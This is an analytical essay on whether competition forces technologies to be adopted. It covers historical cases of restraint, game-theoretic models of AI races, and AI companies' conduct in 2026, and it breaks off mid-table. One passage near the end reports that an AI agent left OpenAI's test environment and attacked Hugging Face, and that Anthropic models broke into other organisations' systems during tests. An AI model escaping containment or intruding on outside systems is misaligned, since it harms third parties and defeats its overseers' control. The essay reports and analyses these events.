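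The 2022 test did not depend on that result, and it filled gaps in the data with a range of statistical estimates instead of assuming that an unrecorded feature was absent. Iron weapons and fortifications survive better than beliefs, so the evidence about them is probably more reliable. But any estimate of a missing value relies on data from societies with better records, which tend to be large and literate. If small societies with few records developed differently, the method would tend to make them look too much like the others.

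In an earlier Seshat paper, Turchin, Currie, Whitehouse and colleagues (2018) examined nine features of 414 societies, including population, hierarchy, writing and money. A single scale, from simple to complex, captured about three-quarters of the variation between them, so societies that grew in one respect usually grew in the others. But such a scale is a limited measure of how alike societies become. Meiji Japan and Qing China could both score highly on it, and it leaves out much of what their inhabitants disagreed about, such as who should rule and what children should learn.

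### Direction, timing and lost societies

Competition probably favoured farming, effective weapons and larger states over the long run, and three very different kinds of evidence support this. None of them would have let anyone predict when a change would happen. Comparable pressure produced broad reforms in Japan decades before it did in China, and in some places foragers lived alongside farmers for many centuries. The evidence that such changes take a fixed form is weaker still, because some societies under pressure centralised while others decentralised, and they combined crops, herds and wild foods in different ways.

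All of this evidence comes from societies that left traces, which can bias the results. Imagine that 60 communities adopt a technology and 40 refuse it, and that half of each group later disappear. The adopters build in stone, so archaeologists find 90% of those that vanished. The refusers build in wood and move often, so archaeologists find only 10% of those that vanished. Archaeologists also know about all the survivors. In their records, 27 of 57 adopters disappeared (47%), compared with only 2 of 22 refusers (9%), so refusing the technology would look much safer than adopting it, even though both groups disappeared at the same rate.

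Historians could therefore underestimate how often competition eliminated societies that refused a technology, because some of those societies are missing from the record. They could also overestimate it if the missing societies include some that lasted for centuries and ended because of a drought or an epidemic, since the range of workable societies would then look narrower than it was. Ancient DNA can recover part of this history. Britain's last foragers left few buildings, but geneticists can tell that later people inherited little DNA from them. Geneticists cannot tell from DNA whether any of these foragers had tried farming and decided against it.

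## Technologies held back despite their advantages

If competition compels adoption, actors who could gain from a technology should rarely forgo it for long. Researchers have collected many apparent exceptions, though in most of them it is unclear how much anyone gave up. The reasons for turning a technology down are easier to study in cases from the past century than in vanished communities, because many of the people involved left records.

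### How researchers chose their cases

Matthijs Maas, an AI governance researcher, has listed about 160 possible cases in which people delayed, avoided or abandoned a technology. His *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) gives examples. Weavers worked for five thousand years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle in 1733. Investors in England neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up "death dust", a radiological weapon. Nobody built the bomb proposed by the physicist Edward Teller, which would have been about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

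These examples show that a useful technology can arrive very late, but few of them show anyone turning down a known advantage. The flying shuttle, for example, came late because nobody had thought of it. Maas says electric cars lost ground in the United States because people saw petrol cars as more masculine, but early batteries also gave electric cars a short range. He also includes Tokugawa Japan's supposed firearms ban, which historians now doubt.

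Maas thinks he has probably undercounted refusals, because abandoned projects leave few traces and people later assume they would never have worked. That is plausible, but a list of apparent refusals cannot show how common refusal is, because that also depends on how many tempting technologies there were. For example, 160 refusals would be remarkable out of 200 but would hardly matter out of 100,000.

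The research group AI Impacts uses a narrower definition. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* covers cases in which an actor had reason to expect substantial value for itself but held back out of concern about harm to others. This excludes a weapon that generals dropped because it was useless. *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, also from AI Impacts, lists only three cases that the group has investigated: nuclear power, geoengineering, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. It lists eleven more as plausible but uninvestigated, including human genetic engineering and various weapons.

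Even the three investigated cases are doubtful. Korzekwa (2023) says in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* that the main problem is not knowing who would have received the value. Infecting volunteers to test covid vaccines might have brought the vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives. But it might have earned Pfizer or Moderna little, because demand for vaccines was not changing that quickly.

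Geoengineering, which here means reflecting sunlight to cool the planet, looks more tempting. Korzekwa puts its possible benefits at $1–10 trillion a year and its cost at $1–10 billion. A country that received 5% of the low estimate of benefits would gain $50 billion a year, five times the high estimate of the cost. But scientists and activists have prevented most of the experiments that would show whether it is safe and works as expected. Korzekwa is also not surprised that nobody has used it yet, since warming is not yet very costly. Nuclear power is therefore the best of the three examples of a technology held back despite its advantages.

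### Five cases of restraint

The table covers nuclear power and four technologies that AI Impacts has not investigated in detail.

| Technology | Expected advantage | Who held back, and how | How long | Breaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reproductive cloning | Genetically related children for some infertile people; in theory, copies of very able people | Nearly all scientists and clinics, through professional norms and many national laws | Since the cloning of Dolly the sheep became public in 1997 | Claims of cloned babies that nobody has substantiated |
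| Heritable genome editing | Children without certain inherited diseases; perhaps other traits later | Most scientists, through professional norms and laws in many countries | Some laws predate the first known births in 2018 | He Jiankui's experiment in China |
| Civilian nuclear power | For some countries, $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year, as AI Impacts estimates | Italy after a referendum, Germany by legislation, the United States partly through costly regulation | Italy since 1987; Germany decided in 2011 and closed its last plants in 2023 | None in Italy or Germany, but France and others kept their plants |
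| Biological weapons | A cheap way to kill or disable many people | The United States by its own decision in 1969; most countries by treaty | The treaty took effect in 1975 | A large secret Soviet programme |
| Nuclear weapons | Protection from attack and influence over rivals | South Africa dismantled its bombs; Sweden, South Korea, Taiwan and others ended their programmes | Mostly between the 1960s and the 1990s | North Korea left the non-proliferation treaty and tested a bomb in 2006 |

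Human cloning offers governments and companies little they could use soon. A cloned child would take about twenty years to grow up and might not share the original person's abilities. The technique was also inefficient at first, since Dolly the sheep was the only lamb born from 277 attempts. Chinese researchers have since cloned monkeys, so technical difficulty now explains less of the restraint than it did in 1997.

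Heritable genome editing makes changes to an embryo's DNA that the resulting person can pass on to their children. In 2018 He Jiankui announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls to make them resistant to HIV, and a third child from his experiment was born later. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. The experiment offered little medical benefit, because doctors could already stop a father with HIV from infecting his children at conception. The case shows that scientists won't always comply with restrictions on a technology just because it offers little advantage, since an ambitious scientist may still want to be the first to use it.

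The cost of restricting nuclear power is much easier to measure. Korzekwa says that safety oversight has made American plants ten times as expensive to build. Suppose that avoiding nuclear power costs a country $10 billion a year, the top of AI Impacts' range, and that its economy is worth $2 trillion, roughly the size of Italy's. The country then loses 0.5% of its income. If that share stays constant, it will always be 0.5% poorer than it could have been, but it will not fall further behind each year. A slightly lower growth rate would eventually cost it much more. This may be why competition has not forced Italy to reverse its policy.

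The history of biological weapons is harder to interpret. The United States ended its offensive programme when it already had nuclear weapons to deter its enemies, and germs are hard to aim and can infect the attacker's own side. The Soviet Union helped sponsor the treaty banning biological weapons, which provided no inspectors, then secretly expanded its own programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

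The Soviet biological weapons programme shows how easily a government can break a treaty that nobody enforces, but it is weaker evidence that competition compels adoption. The United States did not restart its own offensive programme, and there is no clear sign that this put it at a disadvantage. However, Western governments learned the full extent of the Soviet work only after scientists began to defect in 1989, so for most of the period they did not know how much there was to copy.

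Giving up nuclear weapons is the most impressive of the five kinds of restraint because the weapons offer such a large military advantage. By Maas's count, countries undertook or considered about 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Nine countries have the weapons today, which leaves 22 to 29 programmes that didn't produce a lasting arsenal. Some of these may have been little more than discussions. Circumstances also made it easier for many countries to stop. South Korea and Taiwan relied on American protection and gave in to American pressure. South Africa dismantled its bombs as the war in neighbouring Angola wound down and apartheid approached its end. Ukraine handed over the Soviet warheads on its territory in return for security assurances. Russia has since invaded Ukraine, which may discourage other countries from giving up their weapons.

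### Whether bans only delay a technology

Barnett and colleagues think bans can delay a technology with quick and overwhelming advantages but not prevent it. They argue that nuclear power and cloning lack such advantages. Governments can easily restrict nuclear power, they say, because coal, gas and hydroelectric dams do much the same job at nearly the same cost. They say cloning would take decades or even centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage, and it became feasible only about a generation ago.

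Several attempts to restrict technologies have failed. Catholic monarchs licensed and censored printing but could not stop the growth of Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict strong encryption, but the restrictions collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet. In each case, a government was trying to keep a technology from other people who wanted it. These failures are good evidence that one authority struggles to contain designs and software, but weaker evidence about what happens when the actors who would gain from a technology choose to hold back.

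Barnett and colleagues are right that the record on cloning is too short to show whether restraint will last for centuries. If there were a 2% chance each year that someone would break the ban, there would still be about a 55% chance of getting through thirty years without a breach, even though the ban would more likely than not fail within thirty-five. Heritable genome editing has an even shorter record. It also has a substitute, since couples who risk passing on a single-gene disease can usually have their embryos tested and choose one without it.

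Their explanation also works fairly well for nuclear power, but it treats the quality of the substitutes as fixed. Korzekwa argues that restricting a technology can make it less attractive later, because people usually learn to build things more cheaply by building more of them. Suppose a nuclear plant costs 50 and an alternative costs 100, and each cost falls by 20% whenever the total built doubles. If people stop building nuclear plants while the amount built of the alternative doubles five times, the alternative's cost will fall to about 33, and people will choose it over nuclear power even without a ban. The increasing returns that Arthur described can therefore make a delay permanent.

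Nuclear power may have been held back despite its advantages. Korzekwa reports that construction costs in the United States and France fell with experience until about 1970 and then rose, though more gradually in France. He blames regulation and public opposition for much of the American increase. The French increase suggests that these were not the only causes, since building plants is much more acceptable in France than in countries such as Italy.

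Barnett and colleagues consider nuclear weapons the true test of whether people can control technology, because conventional weapons are no substitute for them. Worldwide, the result is what they would predict, since no agreement prevented the bomb or got rid of it. But most of the individual countries that considered building one do without it, and many of them have kept their independence for decades. Barnett and colleagues could answer that an American security guarantee was a substitute. But if governments can create a substitute by making an alliance, the claim that people cannot forgo a technology is much weaker.

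In *No True Scotland*, Maas (writing as criticalmaas) shares Drago's worry that determinists can explain away any awkward case, though he is mostly defending evidence from premodern societies. For the cases here, a determinist would also have to say in advance what counts as a substitute. *Jan Kulveit's Shortform* makes a different objection, that humanity may become better at acting together, which would make past failed bans an unreliable guide to the future. That is possible, but a hope for better coordination is not evidence that any particular ban will hold.

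Whether a delay counts as a different outcome depends on the time limit, and no finite delay can refute a claim without one. A more useful test is whether the ban outlasts the reasons for breaking it. Suppose there is a small chance h each year that the ban collapses, and a small chance q that something removes the temptation first, such as a better substitute or the end of a rivalry. If these chances stay constant, the probability that the temptation disappears first is about

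q / (q + h)

If the ban has a 2% chance of failing each year (h) and the temptation to break it has a 1% chance of ending each year (q), the ban has about a one in three chance of outlasting the temptation. On average, one or the other ends after about 33 years. The claim that bans only delay a technology is certain to be true only if q is zero. A delay can also change the outcome if people use the time to develop a defence.

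### Whether people could forget how to build the bomb

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that the common view that a technology cannot be uninvented is partly wrong. Explicit knowledge is information that people can write down and copy, such as an equation or a diagram. Tacit knowledge is skill that they cannot fully put into words, such as how to ride a bicycle. If building a nuclear bomb requires tacit knowledge, and the people who have it die without training successors, a later generation would have to reinvent the bomb instead of copying it.

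MacKenzie (1996), in *Knowing Machines*, compares this to making Stone Age flint tools. Archaeologists have taught themselves to make such tools, but they had no complete instructions and cannot be sure they use the original methods.

The early history of the atomic bomb gives the argument some support. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a 1995 newspaper article, MacKenzie and Spinardi recall that a future Nobel laureate advised Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet agents a detailed description of the bomb, including measurements. Soviet scientists, with Stalin's full support, still took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to make the original. Britain also took longer, even though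 several British scientists had worked on the American bomb.

These comparisons probably exaggerate the importance of tacit knowledge. The Soviet Union had to build a plutonium industry in a country devastated by war, which would have taken years even with perfect instructions. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* describes a case without this problem. The United States opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore in 1952, and its designers could read everything Los Alamos had written. Their first two tests failed badly, and one did not knock down the tower holding the device. But the designers were also trying out new materials and a much different kind of weapon, so inexperience only partly explains the failures.

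Weapons designers used large computer programs to simulate explosions, but told MacKenzie and Spinardi that they still needed judgement. According to Dennis, an excellent astrophysicist needed about ten years at an American laboratory to become a good designer, and the country had only about fifty such designers at the height of the Cold War.

Documents and computation can replace some of this skill. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes an experiment at Livermore in the 1960s in which three young physicists with no weapons experience produced a credible bomb design from unclassified sources in about three years. However, they did not have to make plutonium, shape explosives or assemble anything, which are the tasks that depend most on practical skill.

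Equipment can also replace some of the skill a technology requires. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method for copying DNA, which at first worked in each laboratory only for one technician with "golden hands". Now laboratories buy a machine and train people to use it. But new equipment may require new skills. Participants at a Stanley Center workshop (2019) expected 3D printing to shift the tacit knowledge that manufacturing requires without eliminating it. Anyone rebuilding the bomb would also know from the start that it can work, which its first designers did not.

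MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that someone willing to take shortcuts might build a crude device fairly quickly. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge slows a weapons programme but does not stop it. Even so, slower rearmament could help a ban last. If every country needed several years to rebuild its weapons, none could quickly gain a decisive advantage, and others would have time to notice and respond. The chance that a ban collapses might then fall as the ban ages, instead of staying constant as in the calculation above.

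Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, argues that lasting disarmament would mean dismantling the whole system behind the weapons, including its materials, skills and institutions, and changing what people think the weapons are for. The change in thinking may matter most. Common Dreams' *Not Stuck With Nuclear Weapons* gives the example of Teller's proposal to dig seaports in the Arctic with hydrogen bombs. People remember the idea, but nobody is tempted by it. This is an easier case than nuclear weapons, though, because the harbours would not have given any country power over another.

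### When restraint lasts

Restraint seems to last longest when whoever holds back gives up little or can get most of the benefit another way. It also helps if others can detect a breach early. A nuclear power station is hard to hide, and MacKenzie and Spinardi note that American intelligence could follow even South Africa's small, secret bomb programme in reasonable detail. Soviet biological weapons were easier to conceal because laboratories and fermenters also have peaceful uses.

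Enforcement probably matters too. For decades, climate scientists avoided research on geoengineering because their colleagues disapproved of it. Paul Crutzen, a prominent atmospheric scientist, broke this taboo in 2006, and Korzekwa reports that two years later the number of papers on the subject had risen more than twentyfold. He Jiankui broke a similar taboo and went to prison, and others did not rush to copy him. Korzekwa adds that regulators find it easier to refuse a technology because people blame them for accidents but give them little credit for benefits, so they can keep refusing even when approval would be worth billions to society.

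Maas thinks countries and companies find it easier to hold back a technology when its development is long, uncertain and unprofitable along the way, when one institution controls the work, and when the public dislikes it. He finds these conditions absent or weaker for AI, where developers can sell intermediate versions. He still thinks restraint is worth studying, because people have abandoned promising technologies for many reasons unrelated to whether they would work.

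The evidence for all these conditions is thin. AI Impacts has estimated a substantial cost to the countries that held back in only one of the five cases, nuclear power, and it had substitutes. Nuclear weapons offered a larger advantage, but many of the countries that gave them up had a powerful ally or faced strong outside pressure. None of the five cases has lasted a century, and several of the conditions tend to occur together. With so few cases, nobody can tell which conditions are necessary or how long restraint would last without them.

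## Game models of races between developers

How much a developer loses by holding back depends partly on what its rivals do, and they face the same decision. Game theory, the mathematical study of such decisions, helps to work out when restraint will last. A model lists each player's possible actions and gives each player a payoff for every combination of actions, which is a number for how good that combination is for that player. A Nash equilibrium is a combination in which no player would gain by changing its own action alone. A race can therefore persist even if every player would prefer that nobody raced.

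### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, modelled two states, such as the United States and China, that want to develop artificial general intelligence. Each state works at a normal pace or accelerates by neglecting precautions. The first to succeed gets a payoff of A and the other gets B. If they make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious state's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c because the technology is more dangerous.

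Suppose A = 10, B = 2, x = 25% and c = 1. Two cautious states each expect 6, the average of 10 and 2. If only one accelerates, it expects 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 − 1 = 7, and the cautious state expects 3. If both accelerate, each expects 5. State 1's payoff comes first in each cell.

| c = 1 | State 2 is cautious | State 2 accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **State 1 is cautious** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **State 1 accelerates** | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

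Each state does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, so both accelerate and end up with 5 each when they could have had 6. This is a prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two suspects who each gain by betraying the other.

If the danger is greater, so that c = 4, the payoffs change as follows.

| c = 4 | State 2 is cautious | State 2 accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **State 1 is cautious** | 6, 6 | 0, 4 |
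| **State 1 accelerates** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Each state now does best to be cautious if its rival is cautious, but still does best to accelerate if its rival accelerates. This game is called a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Mutual caution and a race are therefore both equilibria.

The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

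The left side is what a state gains by accelerating against a cautious rival, before subtracting the danger. Here it equals 2, so the dilemma becomes a stag hunt once c is above 2. This can also happen with c still at 1, if the left side falls below 1. If precautions take less time, so that x rises to 40%, the left side falls to 0.8. If the winner shares more of the benefits, or others can easily copy the technology, B might rise to 7, which reduces the left side to 0.75.

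Even in a stag hunt, caution is the better choice for a state only if it is confident enough that its rival will also be cautious. With these numbers, the chance of that has to be above 2/c, which is 50% when c = 4 and 20% when c = 10.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is bleaker, arguing that the fear of a rival getting there first dominates because a catastrophe that harms everyone cancels out when each side compares its options. In Abraham and colleagues' game, the danger cancels out only if the rival accelerates, because a state then loses c whatever it does. Even this depends on their assumption that one reckless state causes all the danger. If each state that accelerates instead added its own c of 4, each would get −2 when both accelerate, while a cautious state facing a reckless rival would still get 0. Caution would then be best whatever the rival does,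 and a race would no longer be an equilibrium.

Which assumption is more realistic depends on the technology. If one laboratory's mistake would destroy everyone, a second careless laboratory may add little to the danger, but if accidents are smaller or less likely, each careless laboratory adds to it.

Abraham and colleagues also let the states choose again in each round until one of them develops the technology. Suppose that c = 1, so a single round is a prisoner's dilemma, and that neither state earns anything until the technology arrives. Suppose also that each state stays cautious until the other accelerates, then accelerates for good. A state that accelerates first gets 7 if the technology arrives in that round and 5 if it arrives later, when both are accelerating. If the chance of arrival is 10% per round, it can expect 0.1 × 7 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.2, which is less than the 6 it would get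 by staying cautious. If the chance is 60%, it can expect 6.2, so it accelerates.

The dividing line is 50%. A round lasts as long as it takes to notice that a rival has accelerated, so restraint can survive even a prisoner's dilemma if states detect cheating quickly and the finish isn't close. Restraint is harder if accelerating also brings in more money during the race.

### Racing to the Precipice

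*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

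A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures hostility. When e = 0, the team does not mind who wins, and when e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety level s, the other team can win only with a safety level below s − d. It can therefore expect almost s − d from overtaking, compared with (1 − e)s from letting the leader win. It will not overtake if

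(1 − e)s ≥ s − d, or equivalently s ≤ d/e

The leader takes as much care as it can without being overtaken, so it chooses s = d/e, or complete safety if d/e is more than 1. The other team stays close enough behind that the leader would lose by taking any more care.

For example, if the lead is 0.2 and hostility is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4 and there is a 60% chance of disaster. The other team could win by choosing a safety level just below 0.2, but its expected payoff from letting the leader win is already 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. If hostility fell to 0.25, the leader would choose 0.8 and the risk would fall to 20%. If hostility stayed at 0.5 but the lead grew to 0.5, the leader could choose complete safety without being overtaken.

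Armstrong and colleagues then averaged the risk over all the capabilities the teams might have. They did the same for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know nobody's, including their own. With μ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Hostility | Teams | No capabilities known | Only own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
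| 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More hostility and more teams both increase the risk in this model. The risk is lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, because a team that does not know it is weak has no special reason to take risks. Letting teams know each other's capabilities as well as their own can raise or lower the risk, depending on the circumstances. If μ = 3 and e = 1, the risk with two teams is 0% when they know nothing, 15% when each knows only its own capability, and 30% when they know both. Teams that know only their own capability take risks when they are weak, and a weak team wins only if the other is weak too. Teams that know both capabilities also take risks when they are strong but evenly matched.

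The direction of these effects is more informative than the percentages. Setting μ = 1 is an extreme assumption, because it means that a team can make up for the largest possible gap in ability by abandoning all precautions. When μ is large enough and teams know only their own capabilities, adding teams lowers the risk, because the winner is less likely to be weak.

### Adding luck to the race

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. If k₁ and k₂ are the two states' scores, the first wins with probability

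1 / (1 + exp(−m(k₁ − k₂)))

The number m measures how decisive a lead is. A state that is ahead by 0.2 has a 55% chance of winning if m = 1, and an 88% chance if m = 10. When m is small, cutting precautions improves a state's chances only slightly, so states take more care. Risk therefore usually rises with m.

Luck also changes the effect of information. States compete less when they learn they are far apart, but cut precautions to win when they learn they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the added danger from close races outweighs the benefit only when leads are very decisive. In an example with high hostility, public knowledge of capabilities was more dangerous than private knowledge when m, the decisiveness of a lead, was above 6, and safer when it was below 6. A case for secrecy based on the earlier model would be weakest in new fields, where nobody knows which line of research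 will work.

### Waiting until the technology is safer

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, modeled states that can wait until they know how to use a technology more safely. They found that a close race can be safer than one with a clear leader. If the states are very hostile and the laggard is fairly capable, the laggard may cut corners because it expects to lose otherwise. It may then become more careful if it catches up.

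Suppose a lagging developer would suffer 100 units of harm from a disaster and 60 from losing the race. If it waits, it has an 80% chance of losing, for an expected harm of 48. If it deploys a risky version now, it has a 40% chance of winning, a 40% chance of losing and a 20% chance of causing a disaster, for an expected harm of 44, so it gambles. If it drew level, so that waiting carried only a 50% chance of losing, the expected harm from waiting would be 30 and it would wait. It would also wait if it were less hostile to its rival and losing did only 30 units of harm, since the expected harm would then be 24 from waiting and 32 from gambling.

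*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some evidence that people behave like the frustrated laggard in these models. Participants who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development, and participants also responded to their opponents' earlier choices. However, nobody in such an experiment risks a real disaster, and governments and companies may decide differently from individuals.

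Stafford and colleagues also found that making a technology safer can fail to reduce the overall risk, or even increase it. Suppose a state uses a weak version of a weapon, with a 5% chance of disaster, because the powerful version has a 30% chance. If engineers cut the powerful version's risk to 15% and the state switches to it, the chance of disaster triples. This can happen only if the state was avoiding the powerful version because of its risk. If it was already using that version, the improvement would have halved the risk.

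According to *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a laggard will sometimes agree not to pursue one kind of technology if the leader shares other discoveries with it, and both then have reason to keep the agreement.

### Slowing down together

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can see each other's progress and change speed at any moment. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, g, measured as a fraction of the companies' top speed. When the more advanced company gets ahead of that knowledge, it risks a disaster that would end both companies' profits.

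Racing means always developing at top speed. Pacing means that equally advanced companies develop no faster than safety knowledge grows. If one company is ahead, it may stop and let the other catch up, because the other will then have the same reason to avoid a disaster.

Let α be the rate at which a company's profit grows as its own capability improves, and β the rate at which its profit shrinks as its rival's does. If the yearly risk is a constant λ whenever the leader is beyond the safety threshold, there are three cases:

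- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting pacing is not.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both are equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

Suppose a year at top speed raises a company's profit by 10%, a year of its rival's progress lowers it by 6%, and safety knowledge improves at half the companies' top speed. The boundaries are then at yearly risks of 2% and 5%. Because the companies count only their own lost profits, they may race at a risk the public would consider far too high.

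Between 2% and 5%, the same companies with the same payoffs could either race or slow down, depending on what each expects the other to do. If safety knowledge has fallen too far behind, the leader keeps racing because it would lose too much by waiting for that knowledge to catch up. The companies can therefore lose the chance to slow down while they are still deciding whether to trust each other.

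Pacing is harder when companies can develop a system in secret before releasing it, because one of them can build up a lead before its rival responds. In the middle range, pacing may survive only if this period of secrecy is short. Visible progress helps because companies can respond to it, whereas in Armstrong and colleagues' model each team sets its safety level only once.

Other recent work finds conditions under which rivals would choose restraint. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), two states decide whether to race towards superintelligence or pause, and the result depends on the gap between them, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control and how uncertain the technology is. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that accumulating shared risks could make cooperation possible.

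### The German bomb and the missile gap

When both racing and restraint are equilibria, a state may race only because it expects its rival to. That expectation can be false, especially if the rival works in secret. Two twentieth-century cases show how much a false belief can contribute to a race, though both are more complicated than the models.

During the Second World War, Allied scientists feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. Their fear was reasonable, since chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in 1938. But Germany never made a large effort to build a bomb, and its physicists did not achieve a self-sustaining chain reaction. The American project cost about 0.4% of the country's GDP by Emery-Xu and colleagues' figures and had produced three bombs by August 1945. Albert Einstein, who had warned President Roosevelt about the danger in 1939, told *Newsweek* in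 1947 that he "would have done nothing for the bomb" if he had known the Germans would fail.

Fear of Germany also made it harder to stop and check for dangers. Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and privately urged the government to allow time for more calculations. His colleagues showed that ignition was very unlikely, but some worry remained until the first test in July 1945.

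A race can continue after the belief that started it no longer holds. Germany had surrendered two months before that test, so fear of a German bomb explains why the project began much better than why it continued. After the surrender, the United States was still at war with Japan, and the project's vast organisation was close to completing its work.

The supposed missile gap began in the late 1950s, when the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev bluffed that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. In 1961 the Americans learned that the Soviet Union had only 4, compared with their own 40. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000.

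Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the bluff backfired because Khrushchev gave no proof. In their model, a state that knows it is far behind may give up, but one that only suspects it is behind takes greater risks. This plausibly explains the American reaction in the late 1950s, but on these figures the United States built about 96% of its missiles after it learned the truth. False belief therefore cannot be the whole explanation. Earlier orders, domestic politics or the expectation that the Soviet Union would catch up may have kept the build-up going. Emery-Xu and colleagues also chose their cases to illustrate the model, so the cases do not test it.

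### Where the payoffs come from

None of these models is evidence that someone must build a dangerous technology. Abraham and colleagues assume that exactly one state will develop artificial general intelligence, and the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model can take more care but cannot decline to build. Both models start from the first step in the argument for an inevitable competitive future, which is that the technology will come no matter who works on it.

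The models can show that certain payoffs and beliefs lead to a race. The modellers choose those payoffs and do not explain whether anyone could change them. Some probably depend mostly on the technology, such as how much damage an accident would do. Others depend on people, such as how much a winner shares, how hostile the rivals are and how quickly each can see what the others are doing.

A race would be inevitable only if nearly all feasible payoffs and beliefs led to one. In Abraham and colleagues' one-round game with the numbers above, racing is the only equilibrium when c is below 2, but both sides could hold back when c is above 2. Nobody has measured c for advanced AI, and rivals who disagree about it may also disagree about which game they are playing.

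## What AI developers have done under competition

It is hard to measure what a developer would lose by holding back, but its conduct gives some idea. If competition left AI companies no choice, they would rarely stop useful work for safety, and a company that did would lose ground. In 2026, companies stopped or postponed work several times, for between eleven days and about four months. These cases are evidence that companies do have a choice only to the extent that the restraint set the company back and lasted, and that the company acted without waiting for its rivals or for an accident.

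Most of the evidence concerns OpenAI and Anthropic. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Both companies publish a good deal about their own conduct, but outsiders can check only some of it.

### Signs of competitive pressure

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company intends to have as its models become more dangerous. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that pledge in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The leading team in Armstrong and colleagues' model behaves similarly, taking only as much care as its lead allows.

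The revision is good evidence of what Anthropic expected to lose by pausing, but weaker evidence of what it would have lost, because a company that gives up a promise in advance never finds out whether it could have withstood the losses from keeping it.

Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year, up 77% from $410 billion. These totals do not show whether the companies are spending this much because they fear falling behind or because they expect customers to pay for the results. Either way, the investment makes it more expensive to hold back later, because an idle data centre loses value while earning nothing.

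Anthropic now has public shareholders to consider too. It raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches, quotes a warning in Anthropic's prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". Companies have legal reasons to list every conceivable risk in a prospectus, so the warning does not show how much Anthropic expected these measures to slow it down.

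The American government has refused to slow development. At a summit of Pacific countries in Shenzhen on 19 November, President Trump said that the United States opposed "anything to control or stifle SI", using his administration's name for AI, short for "superintelligence" (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). In September he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). But he also credits AI with extraordinary prosperity, so he might refuse to slow it down even if the United States had no rival.

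### What the companies stopped

In mid-July 2026 an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks by itself, left OpenAI's test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Later that month Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three organisations' computer systems during tests. Both companies then stopped some of their work, and both held back again in the autumn.

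| Company | What it stopped | What continued | How long | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
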